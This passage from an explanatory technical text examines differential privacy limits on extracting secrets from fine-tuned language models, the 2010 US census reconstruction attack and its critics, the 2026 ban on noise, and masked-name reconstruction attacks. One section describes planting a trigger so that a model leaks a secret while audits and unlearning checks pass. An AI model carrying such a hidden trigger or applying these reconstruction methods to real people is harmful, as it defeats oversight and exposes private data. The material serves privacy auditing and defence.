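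The replacement bound means that the release can multiply the odds on any guess by at most e^ε. In the earlier example, fourteen answers that each doubled the odds raised the probability that the teacher had the nerve disease from 1 in 10,000 to about 62%. If the hospital trains with ε = 1, everything its model reveals about her note can multiply the odds by at most about 2.7, whether the attacker collects fourteen answers or a million. The probability then stays below 3 in 10,000. With ε = 5, it could reach about 1.5%.

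The bound extends to attacks on many people at once if their secrets are independent. If each of 1,000 patients has one of ten equally likely diagnoses, an attacker who guesses blindly gets about 100 right. At ε = 0.5, access to the model can raise the expected number to at most about 155.

### What delta adds

Training with DP-SGD always has a δ above zero, which raises the first limit to e^ε · κ + δ and the second to 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ − δ). For secrets that are very hard to guess, δ can matter more than ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the figures for the diagnosis barely change, but the limit for the six-digit number at ε = 0.5 rises from 0.00016% to about 0.0012%, most of which comes from δ.

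An example from OpenDP's teaching material shows why δ has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. With 10,000 patients, δ is 0.0001 and each patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed, but the procedure always exposes someone. OpenDP therefore recommends a δ far below 1/n, ideally around 2⁻⁵⁰.

### When the bound is exact

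Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove the extraction bound for an attacker who queries a language model as a user would. The attacker knows the public beginning of a record and wants the secret that follows. They may send any number of prompts, adapt each one to earlier replies and see the probability of every possible next token. They then submit up to m candidates and win if one of them is the secret. The baseline κ is now the combined probability of the m likeliest candidates, so four guesses at a six-digit number give κ = 0.000004. The bound does not depend on the number of prompts. If the attacker can query several models trained on the same data, the bound holds with the models' combined privacy guarantee.

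Kulynych and colleagues had already bounded re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction by the same expression. Che and colleagues add that nobody can improve this bound in general, because for every baseline of the form m/N, some differentially private procedure leaks exactly as much as the bound allows.

When ten diagnoses are equally likely, ε = 0.5 and the teacher's note is in the data, the procedure publishes her true diagnosis with probability 7.2% and otherwise publishes one of the ten at random. A random pick is right one time in ten, so the published diagnosis is correct 16.5% of the time. If her note is absent, the procedure always picks at random. At ε = 5, the corresponding procedure publishes the correct diagnosis 99.4% of the time when her note is in the data and still satisfies the definition.

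Nobody would train a language model this way, and DP-SGD may leak far less. When Che and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model with ε from 0.05 to 16, they extracted none of the secrets they had planted, even those that appeared eight times. But a hospital that relies on the value of ε alone cannot rule out the worst case.

The exact bound also tells an auditor when DP is enough. To keep an attacker's success below a risk τ of at most one half, whatever the DP procedure, it suffices that

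H ≥ ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ)

Here H is the min-entropy of the secret, which is h bits if the secret's most likely value has probability 1/2ʰ. For ε = 5, one guess and a risk of 1%, the condition requires H to be at least 13.9 bits. A random six-digit number has 19.9 bits and passes, a random four-digit PIN has 13.3 and narrowly fails, and the diagnosis has 3.3 and fails. If all values are equally likely, the condition is also necessary.

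The same threshold applies to canary tests. In one of Che and colleagues' tests, a procedure with ε = 1 leaked a 2.5-bit canary 41% of the time, which did not violate its guarantee because the bound for that canary was 76%. The same procedure leaked a 10-bit canary 1% of the time. Recovering an easily guessed canary therefore does not show that the DP claim is false. In another test, with a threshold of 9.09 bits, guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it.

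### Likely text and leaked text

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that differential privacy (DP) is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent extraction. Extraction depends on a text's absolute probability, whereas DP limits how much one record can change that probability. A program that ignores its data and always prints the same proverb has ε = 0, even though the proverb's probability is 1. Conversely, if one record raises a sentence's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, the change is enormous by the standard of DP, but the sentence is still too unlikely to appear in practice.

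Their formal proof is less direct than these examples. It shows that if the text's baseline probability exceeds one third, the upper bound on extraction is higher at every ε than the upper bound on telling two training sets apart. This does not show that any model reaches those bounds. The conclusion is still right, and Che and colleagues' theorem shows where it applies. If someone extracts a secret from a DP model with probability above τ, the secret must have been too easy to guess for that threshold.

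Liu and colleagues instead propose measuring extraction by the number of queries it takes. A system is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of l tokens. They estimate b from the model's ranking of each correct next token. If that token ranks r-th, at least r − 1 others are at least as likely, so no sampling settings can raise its probability above 1/r. A three-token secret with ranks 1, 4 and 8 therefore has a probability of at most 1/32 per attempt, which gives b = 5.

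They used this measure on GPT-2, a small older model, after fine-tuning it on the Enron emails with DP. The training noise reduced the share of extractable sequences, but lowering ε further did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude, especially for ten-token sequences. Many of the sequences that remained extractable may have been text the model could have produced anyway. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that emails from the training set were generally only slightly easier to extract than emails the model had never seen, and that form emails and standard notices were among the easiest.

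The right measure depends on the harm. A publisher may object to a model that reproduces a famous page, even if the page is easy to predict. For the teacher's diagnosis, the increase over the baseline shows whether her note leaked.

### Audits that pass a leaking model

DP also bounds Feldman's measure of memorization, which is how much training on an example changes the model's prediction of that example. Che and colleagues prove that for any score between 0 and 1, and with δ = 0, the change is at most tanh(ε/2), which is 0.24 at ε = 0.5 and 0.99 at ε = 5. They also show that a low memorization score doesn't rule out extraction, at least for the scores auditors commonly use, which are computed only from the probabilities a model assigns along the record's own text. They construct one model that has a low memorization score but allows extraction, and another that has a high score but doesn't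 allow it.

A model can memorize a secret that nobody can extract. This happens if, at each step of the secret, the model gives equal probability to the true token and to several random decoys. With four options at each of four steps, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely continuations. Training has made the true tokens far more likely than before, but nothing distinguishes the true sequence from the other 255. When Che and colleagues trained a language model on data of this kind, a loss test (a check of how well the model predicts a text) perfectly separated the secret from unseen text. But a list of sixteen candidates contained the secret in only 1 of 16 trials, as expected by chance.

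The opposite model reveals the secret while the scores stay at zero. It behaves like an untouched model on every part of the record's text, but outputs the secret when given a reserved trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the record.

Che and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a trigger, using two open models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included documents that connected the trigger to a secret, but not the secret's own document. The trigger then made the models output the secret at least 98% of the time, while that document's opening essentially never did. An audit that prompts with the opening would therefore have passed both models. Standard membership tests with a 5% false-alarm rate detected only 8% to 23% of one- or two-token secrets, but 94% to 98% of sixteen-token secrets, because the model had learned the transitions within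 the longer ones. A more computationally intensive test, which trains comparison models, detected all of the secrets.

Even that test failed on another system, an unmodified model behind a lookup that returns the secret when it receives the trigger. The test scored exactly 0.5, no better than chance, although the trigger worked every time. Che and colleagues also tried to delete the secret by running two unlearning methods on both fine-tuned models until a standard check indicated that the content was gone. The trigger still worked every time in three of the four cases, and 81% of the time in the fourth. The methods are designed to preserve what the model learned from the rest of the data, which still included the trigger documents.

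These leaks require someone who controls the training run or how the model is served. When the researchers also trained the model on the record itself, they detected it immediately with the usual scores. The hidden trigger is therefore more a threat from a dishonest developer or supplier than an accident to expect in a hospital.

The DP bound avoids this problem because it covers every possible prompt, including triggers that no auditor would think to try. But it must cover the whole system, since DP in training does not protect a lookup added afterwards. It must also cover, as a group, all the documents that contain the secret. A smaller version of the experiment had 64 such documents.

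### Several copies and several authors

If the unit of privacy is one document, a secret in k documents is protected only up to a factor of e^(kε), as with the teacher's ten notes earlier. This is called group privacy. At ε = 5, the upper bound on the chance of guessing the six-digit number is 0.015% if it appears in one note, 2.2% in two, and practically 100% in three.

Delta grows as well. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one document, the standard conversion gives a δ of about 0.13 for ten documents.

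Multiplying ε by k somewhat overstates how much a model can memorize from k copies of a fact. Che and colleagues calculated the exact ceiling, which is 0.632 for two copies at ε = 1, compared with 0.762 under the simple rule. With ten copies the ceiling is 0.993, so the exact calculation helps little when a fact appears often.

Making the person the unit of privacy doesn't protect a fact that other people also write about. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice messages her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in Bob's messages. Making the whole conversation the unit removes Bob's replies to Alice, but not his conversation with Charlie.

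Text written entirely by others can expose a person. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found an employee who had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. No choice of k separates secrets from common knowledge, because revealing a secret can still do harm when many people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before publication.

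DP can protect privacy, as Brown and colleagues put it, "to the extent that withholding one user's data from the dataset can." The extraction bound leads to the same conclusion, because Che and colleagues include in the baseline everything the attacker could know from the rest of the training data. If Bob's message to Charlie is still in that data, the baseline for Alice's divorce is close to 100%, and the theorem permits a success rate of 100%.

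Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors meant for the public, and adapt them to private data only for the user's own local use. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) instead makes each secret the unit of protection. The developer lists the secrets, marks every document that contains each one, and sets a limit on the chance that an attacker can reconstruct it, given how easy it was to guess beforehand. The method then samples the training data so that no secret appears too often. It needed about an eighth of the noise required when training on the full dataset.

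In principle this would cover Alice's divorce, provided that someone marks Bob's messages as well. Ganesh and colleagues call identifying such messages perhaps the hardest part of using their definition, and they did not test a way to do it. They also assume that the existence of a secret is public and only its content needs protection. This assumption suits their example, a trading company that trains on its own code, better than a hospital, where the fact that someone is a patient can be sensitive.

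### Patterns in the population

DP also allows a model to reveal patterns in the population, such as the link between the drug and the nerve disease. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients take the drug, and 900 of them, including the teacher, have the disease. Without her note, the share would be 899 out of 999, which is also about 90%. A DP model can therefore learn this pattern almost equally well with or without her note. Someone who knows she takes the drug and had put her chance of having the disease at 10% can ask the model about the drug and raise that estimate to 90%.

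This does not contradict the bound of 16.5% for a 10% baseline at ε = 0.5, because the baseline has to include what the other patients' notes reveal, which makes it 90% here. The bound for a 90% baseline is 93.9%, so her own note can add at most about four percentage points. The 10% baselines in the earlier examples assume that the rest of the data gives no further clue.

Under group privacy, the limit on how much a model can reveal about a pattern loosens as the pattern rests on more people. If it rests on 900 patients, DP at ε = 0.5 per patient allows their combined data to change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to e^450, which is effectively no restriction. If it rests on three relatives in one village, the factor is at most e^1.5, or about 4.5.

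## Reconstruction of census records from published tables

The US Census Bureau ran the largest trial of these ideas on real data, an attack on the tables from its 2010 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), all Bureau employees or contractors when they did the work, describe it in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau cited earlier versions of the results to justify adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census, and critics have disputed the results ever since.

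### Two sets of rules for the same data

The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people in 6.2 million inhabited blocks. A block is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes figures, and some blocks have a single resident. The Bureau protected the records mainly by swapping a small share of households with similar households nearby before computing any tables. Swapping left the number of people and the number of adults on each block exact.

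After swapping, the Bureau further protected individual records before release by removing names, taking a 10% sample, altering some values and giving no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. It could publish tables for areas as small as a single block without further protection, and it published more than 150 billion statistics from the census. These rules made sense only if nobody could reconstruct the records from the tables.

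### Solving for the people on a block

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and tried to recover five variables for every person: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). The 34 sets contain about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas, or 16 per person.

Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females on each block in each of 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and wider bands above that. The attacker can therefore write down one line per resident with the correct sex and age group. The remaining task is to decide which of the 126 combinations of race and ethnicity belongs on each line.

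Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), two critics of the Bureau, show in *Escalation of Commitment* how this can work with simple arithmetic. A block in Manhattan had 50 women aged 22 to 24. According to one table, 44 of them were White, and according to another, 43 were White and not Hispanic, so one was White and Hispanic. Five were Asian, and none of these five was Hispanic, because the block had no Hispanic Asian residents. The last woman was listed as "other race". Another table lists two of the 50 as Hispanic, so the second must be the woman of "other race", although no table gives her sex, age, race and ethnicity together.

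For blocks where such shortcuts no longer help, Abowd and colleagues wrote every published count as an equation and used a commercial solver to find whole numbers that satisfy all the equations.

Anyone with the published tables can calculate a limit on the errors in a reconstruction. The researchers wrote a second program that finds the maximum difference between any two sets of records that both reproduce the tables. The swapped file is one such set, so a reconstruction cannot differ from it by more than this maximum. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the maximum is zero because only one set of records fits. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records can be wrong on any variable, with age measured in the 38 groups. When the researchers left out two of the 34 table sets, the number of people on blocks with only one solution fell from 97 million to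 83 million. Using more than 34 could only improve the reconstruction.

The limits refer to the swapped file. 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched people's actual answers on all five variables when ages were grouped, and 46.6% matched when ages were exact. The swapped file agreed with the actual answers for 96.4% of people, so swapping had hidden little. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) attributes this to the low swap rate and the many totals that swapping had to leave unchanged. Swapping hid more on blocks with fewer than ten residents, where 74% of the reconstructed records were correct.

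### Attaching names

A reconstructed record has no name. To add one, the attacker needs a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as a person on the list, then copies the record's race and ethnicity to that person's entry.

Abowd and colleagues tried this with two lists. The first combined files that the Bureau had bought from four data vendors around 2010. Only 37% of its usable entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. To simulate an attacker with excellent data, they made the second list from the census responses themselves, leaving out race and ethnicity.

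With the better list, the attack found a match for 267.8 million people and gave the correct race and ethnicity for 77.9% of them. But many blocks are homogeneous, so an attacker who assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 76.6% of the time. With the vendors' list, this baseline is more accurate than the attack (45.9% versus 41.2%). The national figures therefore show almost no leakage.

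Average accuracy does not show which people the baseline gets wrong. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing the majority race is right for nine people and wrong for the tenth. If the tenth person's form had been missing, the tables would have shown no Asian residents. An attacker who correctly identifies this person's race must therefore have learned it from that person's own answers. Differential privacy formalizes this comparison between what is published with and without one person's data.

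Abowd and colleagues looked at the 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, who were the block's only resident of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The attack matched 2.42 million of them and inferred race and ethnicity correctly for 2.30 million, or 95% of those matched. Guessing the most common combination was right for 2.5%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2%.

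The paper's abstract somewhat overstates the result when it says that an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy. The attack produced a correct answer for 68% of them. Most of the others had no matching record, because swapping had moved theirs to another block. With the vendors' list, the group shrinks to 908,000 people, and the attack was right about 560,000 of them. In addition, the 95% applies to people who actually differ from their neighbours, but an attacker can see only whose reconstructed records differ, and some of those records are misleading because swapping placed them on the block.

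### Three objections

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021), written outside the Bureau, was the first published test of how many matches to expect by chance. At the time, the Bureau had reported only that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn from the national distribution of age and sex, then picked random combinations of age and sex. These combinations matched at least one person on the block 52.6% of the time.

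That figure is not directly comparable with 46.48% because it leaves out race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper therefore also guessed that each person had the majority race and ethnicity, which is right for 77.8% of people. The combined result was 40.9%, less than six percentage points below the Bureau's attack.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation counts matches too generously. They use the Bureau's method, which matches each real person at most once. If an attacker guesses that a block has ten 34-year-old women and it has only one, this method counts one match, while checking each guess for a similar person on the block counts ten. Exact ages matter even more, because block tables mostly give ages in bands, and an attacker who guesses the year within a band is usually wrong. Matching on bands instead of years raises the share of correct records from 46.6% to 91.9%. Ruggles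 and Van Riper accepted that a published table could be rearranged into nearly perfect individual records, apart from the exact ages.

They were right that a match rate means nothing without a baseline, and the later paper's national figures support this. Their conclusion that reconstruction does little better than "a roll of the dice" does not hold for people who differ from their neighbours. They also argued that an intruder could never tell which inferences were true. Ruggles added in a later exchange that an investigator sent to check the inferences would soon give up, because most were wrong. But for the 97 million people on exactly solved blocks, the attacker can tell that a record matches the swapped file, though not whether the household was swapped.

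Francis (2022) went further in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* by making the majority guess from a version of the 2010 tables to which the Bureau's new protection had added noise. He assigned everyone on a block its most common race and ethnicity. The guesses were right 75% of the time for 98% of people, and practically always right for 11%. The Bureau's attack on the unprotected tables was also right 75% of the time, but for 85% of people, and it required their age and sex as well as their address. Francis called his method a "non-attack" because the Bureau publishes block tables so that people can learn what a neighbourhood is like. He argued that if such inferences are acceptable, the Bureau had not shown that its own attack did any harm.

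This was a sound criticism of the evidence then available, and Abowd and colleagues confirm it with their own majority baseline. But the non-attack is wrong by design about everyone outside the majority, so it cannot show that those people are safe. Francis asked the Bureau for cases in which an attack reveals much more than the tables are meant to, and the 2.30 million correct answers about unusual residents are such cases. He also suspected that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on the noisy tables. When the Bureau ran it on them, accuracy for the vulnerable group dropped from 95% to 22%.

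Muralidhar and Ruggles object to each stage of the attack. They say that the reconstruction amounts to looking up tables, and that simple arithmetic recovers everyone on 88% of inhabited blocks. They put all mixed-race residents in one category, which probably helps explain why their figure exceeds the Bureau's 70%. The simplicity of the method refutes the Bureau's claim that new technology had created the danger, but it also makes the danger look greater, because more people can carry out an easy attack. Abowd and colleagues make the same point about their simplest example.

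The objection to the matching is stronger. If ten women on a block have the same age group, race and ethnicity, the procedure assigns them ten names arbitrarily and counts all ten as confirmed. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique on their block by sex and age group, yet the Bureau claimed matches for 97%. They also call the confirmation circular, since the name comes from the attacker's list and the Bureau then checks it against the same name in the census. Both points undermine the national totals as counts of people "reidentified". These points matter much less for the vulnerable group, because everyone in it is unique and the test is whether the attacker, who already has the name, gets the race and ethnicity right.

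Muralidhar and Ruggles add that an attacker can recover only swapped data, so vulnerable people remain protected. The results contradict this for about two thirds of these people. But nobody has documented a real case in which an outsider identified someone from these tables, and race and ethnicity are often easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues say that they used these variables only as an illustration, and that people might care more about whether a child is adopted or a couple is same-sex. Their attack did not recover such facts, and whether one could is still an open question. The census has far fewer detailed tables on family relationships, and Muralidhar and Ruggles expect that many different solutions would fit them.

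### Noise in the 2020 census

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a system that added random noise to the counts under a form of differential privacy, then adjusted the results so that every count was a whole number and none was negative. The system added no noise to state populations, so it could not affect how many House seats each state received.

Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 data through this system and through two stronger versions of swapping, then attacked each output using the better list. The table shows the results for the 3.36 million vulnerable people.

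| Protection or guess | Matched (thousands) | Correct (thousands) | Correct among matched | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 swapping | 2,418 | 2,301 | 95.2% | 68% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3,194 | 3,111 | 97.4% | 92% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2,014 | 1,568 | 77.9% | 47% |
| 2020 noise | 671 | 147 | 21.8% | 4% |
| Guess in proportion to the block | 2,418 | 488 | 20.2% | 15% |
| Guess the block's majority | 2,418 | 61 | 2.5% | 2% |

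The 5% experiment did worse than the real 2010 swapping because it did not concentrate on small blocks. Swapping half of all homes still left the attack right about three times in four, and made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. Ruggles and Van Riper noticed that extreme swapping barely changed the overall match rate and took this as a sign that the matches were due to chance, but chance alone would have made the attack right about 20% of the time for the vulnerable group.

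The researchers also tested suppression, or leaving figures out. The 1980 census rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used to draw voting districts. Mapmakers need those tables because they build districts of equal population out of blocks.

The 2020 system also makes the data less accurate. In the test on 2010 data, only 36.7% of its output records agreed with people's real answers on all five variables, compared with 96.4% after the old swapping. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, the figure was 8%. These low rates reflect protection as well as damage, since the system is supposed to make single records unreliable. For users of the tables, the error in each count is more relevant. Francis compared the two versions' counts of the largest racial group on each block and found that they differed by less than ten people on most blocks. An error of that size matters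 little on a block of 1,000 people but a great deal on a block of eight. Muralidhar and Ruggles list some odd results, including blocks that lie entirely under water and blocks with children but no adults.

These errors partly cancel when blocks are added together. Cory McCartan, a statistician who analysed the data for a court case, told The Center Square (*Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues*, 2026) that drawing districts with detailed racial data can magnify the errors. He also said other sources of census error are larger across a whole district.

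Critics also doubt the privacy guarantee. According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, the Bureau raised ε in steps from 4.2 to 39.91 as users complained about accuracy. At 39.91, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is no limit in practice. For the redistricting tables, the published value is 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that this value understates the protection. The Bureau tracked its noise with a finer measure, and converting the result into ε and δ leaves out much of the guarantee.

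In this analysis, an attacker tries to distinguish two versions of the census that differ in one person's record. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the original guarantee is as strong as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0, so the attacker can detect the difference at most about 70% of the time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the equivalent is ε = 2.94 and the limit is about 95%. The guarantee for these tables therefore restricts attackers, but not by much in the worst case. The 2020 system's success in the Bureau's own test shows only that it stops the attack used in that test, which could be far from the worst case.

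### Fewer statistics and artificial records

The attack on the 2010 census used billions of exact counts. When fewer statistics are published, many different datasets fit them, and a full reconstruction is mostly guesswork. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) targets single records instead. The attack generates claims about them, such as the existence of a household of a certain kind, and keeps those that hold in every dataset consistent with the published figures. A release can therefore reveal some records with certainty even if most of the data remain unknown. DeSIA, another attack from 2025, instead estimates one person's unknown attribute from a small set of published aggregates. The share of blocks with a unique solution can therefore understate how many people are at risk.

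Some agencies and companies release synthetic data instead of tables. They fit a statistical model to the real records and publish artificial ones drawn from it. No artificial record belongs to a real person, but the file is useful only if counts made from it are close to the real counts. An attacker can treat those counts as noisy versions of the real ones and solve for the original records, as in the Dinur-Nissim attack. *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026), a review by winners of a competition run by the US standards institute NIST, covers attacks on such files and cites a linear attack of this kind by Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2024). People's privacy depends on how accurately the file reproduces the original counts and on whether the model was fitted with differential privacy, because making the records artificial doesn't protect anyone by itself.

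### The 2026 ban on noise

The US government reversed its policy on 4 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The preferred method is now coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, merging groups or giving ranges. Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would make the product largely useless.

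The order defines noise as random values added to data. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers the main protections of every census since 1990. The ban does not affect products already released, and the Bureau can still use internal files that contain noise if it adds no more noise to them.

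The order makes accuracy a "primary objective". The Bureau says that noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. A department spokesperson, quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but she did not reply when asked for examples.

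Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, which adds noise to data, in the redistricting data, then dropped the case. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by a senior adviser to President Trump, sued to force new 2020 census results, although the state totals contained no noise. According to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), redistricting data without noise were last available in 1980, with much less detail on race and location.

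*Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by APDU, an association of people who use public data, points out that the ban's critics include people who had opposed the 2020 system. APDU expects the ban to result in less privacy, less usable data or both. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the trade-off noise was meant to manage will remain after the ban. Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening would reduce the detail of the 2030 redistricting data "drastically", and that most mapmakers would probably find the data unusable.

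Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that in the Census Bureau's own simulation, only about 10% of the data in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of employment statistics, could be published without noise.

Within two months, on 4 August, the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households, without giving a new date. In a letter to the Secretary of Commerce, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order. The Bureau released the *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) on 29 October. They cover areas with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter supplement covers those with at least 20,000. Smaller areas depend on estimates that pool five years of answers. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026)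 said it was working toward releasing the next set in January 2027.

The survey will move gradually to the permitted methods by 2029. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A later administration could revoke the order before then.

### What rounding and grouping can protect

The Dinur-Nissim theorems assume a limit on the size of the errors, whatever their source. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by at most five. That is a large error for a block of 16 people but a very small one for a city of a million, where the textbook proof shows that an attacker with enough varied counts can recover all but 6,400 of a million secret bits. Rounding can therefore protect people only if the agency also limits how many overlapping counts it publishes, and the order sets no such limit.

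Rounding also has a weakness that random noise lacks, because the same count always rounds to the same number. In the earlier lupus example, the employer's two counts, 417 and 418, become 415 and 420 when rounded to the nearest five. The employer knows that the true count rose by at most one, so the jump proves that the new employee has lupus. If the counts had been 415 and 416, both would have rounded to 415 and the employer would have learned little. Fixed rounding therefore fully exposes some people and protects others, depending on whether adding them moves the count across a rounding threshold.

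For the same reason, no method that the order allows can satisfy differential privacy unless it ignores the data. Without randomness, each dataset leads to exactly one publication. If the method uses the data, some two datasets that differ in one person lead to different publications. The first publication then has probability 1 with one dataset and 0 with the other, which violates differential privacy for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

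Grouping limits what an attacker can learn. In the 2010 attack, the age bands at block level hid most exact ages. But the counts for each group are still exact, and a person who is alone in a group is as exposed as before. An attacker can also combine groups from different tables. If one table counts people aged 60 to 64 and another counts those aged 62 to 64, subtraction gives the number aged 60 or 61. The Bureau derived the 38 age groups in its attack by combining tables this way, since no single block table divided all ages so finely.

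An attacker can often recover a suppressed figure by subtraction. If a row adds up to 20 and the visible cells are 12 and 5, the hidden cell is 3. To prevent this, the agency has to hide other cells too, which the 1980 rules did not require.

Coarsening and suppression can protect people, mainly by reducing how much an agency publishes, but the remaining figures aren't always more accurate than figures with added noise. Suppose a new voting district consists of 100 blocks with four residents each. If the agency rounds each block's count to the nearest ten, the district appears to have no residents. If it instead adds independent noise that averages zero and is typically about three people per block, the sum will usually be within about 60 of the true 400. The agency could publish a separate total for the district, but it doesn't know the boundaries in advance, and every extra total gives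 attackers another equation to use in reconstructing the records.

### From census tables to language models

Averages can mislead for language models, as they did in the national census figures, where people who differed from their neighbours were not visible. A hospital that tests its fine-tuned model on average patients could find no leakage and miss a leak about the schoolteacher with the rare disease. It needs to measure the attack's success separately for patients whose facts are hard to guess from everyone else's.

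Linkage also applies to language models, so leaving names out of a model's training data gives little protection if its answers can reveal enough other details to find the person on a list of names.

The solver used to reconstruct census records does not work on a language model, because the model's answers do not provide the equations it needs. Nearly everybody takes part in a census, but someone who questions a language model may not know whether a person's data were used to train it. They also cannot calculate from the answers alone that only one set of training records is possible.

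Agencies choose their tables before publication, so they can test attacks on the complete release first. A chatbot developer cannot list all the prompts that people will send. A failed attack on a model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on a finished set of tables, even when both attacks use the best known methods.

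## Experiments that recover personal details from fine-tuned models

An outsider who queries a hospital's model usually cannot check a guess about a patient. Researchers therefore fine-tune their own model on records they hold, attack it as an outsider would, and compare each guess with the records.

### Gather, score and subtract

Most of these attacks follow the same procedure. The attacker starts from something they know about a person, such as a sentence with the name blanked out, and samples many completions from the model. Software that recognizes names, dates and places extracts every value of the right kind as a candidate. The attacker then puts each candidate into the gap and divides the probability the model assigns to it by the probability assigned by a model that has not seen the private data. In practice, this is done by subtracting the logarithms of the two probabilities.

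Suppose the attacker wants the diagnosis of the village schoolteacher and has gathered three candidates.

| Candidate | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Ratio | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Migraine | 12% | 12% | 1 | 0 |
| Nerve disease | 6% | 0.1% | 60 | 4.09 |

Without the subtraction, high blood pressure ranks first because it is common at her age. The subtraction moves the nerve disease to the top because fine-tuning made that answer 60 times as likely.

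The base model (the model before fine-tuning) was not trained on any of the hospital's notes, so the increase could come from notes about other patients in the village and does not prove that the teacher's own note leaked. A better comparison is a shadow model, which the attacker fine-tunes on similar notes that do not include hers.

Subtraction can also make a guess worse. Suppose the teacher really has high blood pressure, and her note doubled the probability of that answer from 25% to 50%. If other patients' notes raised the probability of the nerve disease from 0.01% to 0.1%, the attacker picks the nerve disease because its ratio is 10 rather than 2, even though its probability is still very low. Researchers have to remove what was already plausible to measure the leak, but an attacker who wants to be right should use that information too.

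### Filling in masked names

These experiments follow the approach of Lukas and colleagues, who in 2023 defined reconstruction as filling in masked personal details. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron emails and online reviews of healthcare providers. The attacker had the text with the personal details masked, sampled 64 candidates for each missing name, and chose the one that made the whole passage most probable.

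On the most vulnerable model for each dataset, the attack recovered 18% of the masked names in the judgments, 15% in the emails and 6% in the reviews. An older method, which lets the model continue the text before the gap, recovered 6%, 2% and 2%, respectively.

The attack's main weakness was finding candidate names. In the emails, it ranked the right name first about 70% of the time when that name was in the candidate pool, but the name was often missing from the pool. When the researchers supplied a list of 100 names that included the right one, the attack picked it 70% of the time for the judgments, 50% for the emails and 28% for the reviews. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

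Lukas and colleagues did not count names that the base model already predicted correctly. This excludes the names of famous people and names that anyone could infer from the passage, for instance from a web address. The count still includes names that the fine-tuned model could predict from what it learned in other emails, such as who usually writes to whom.

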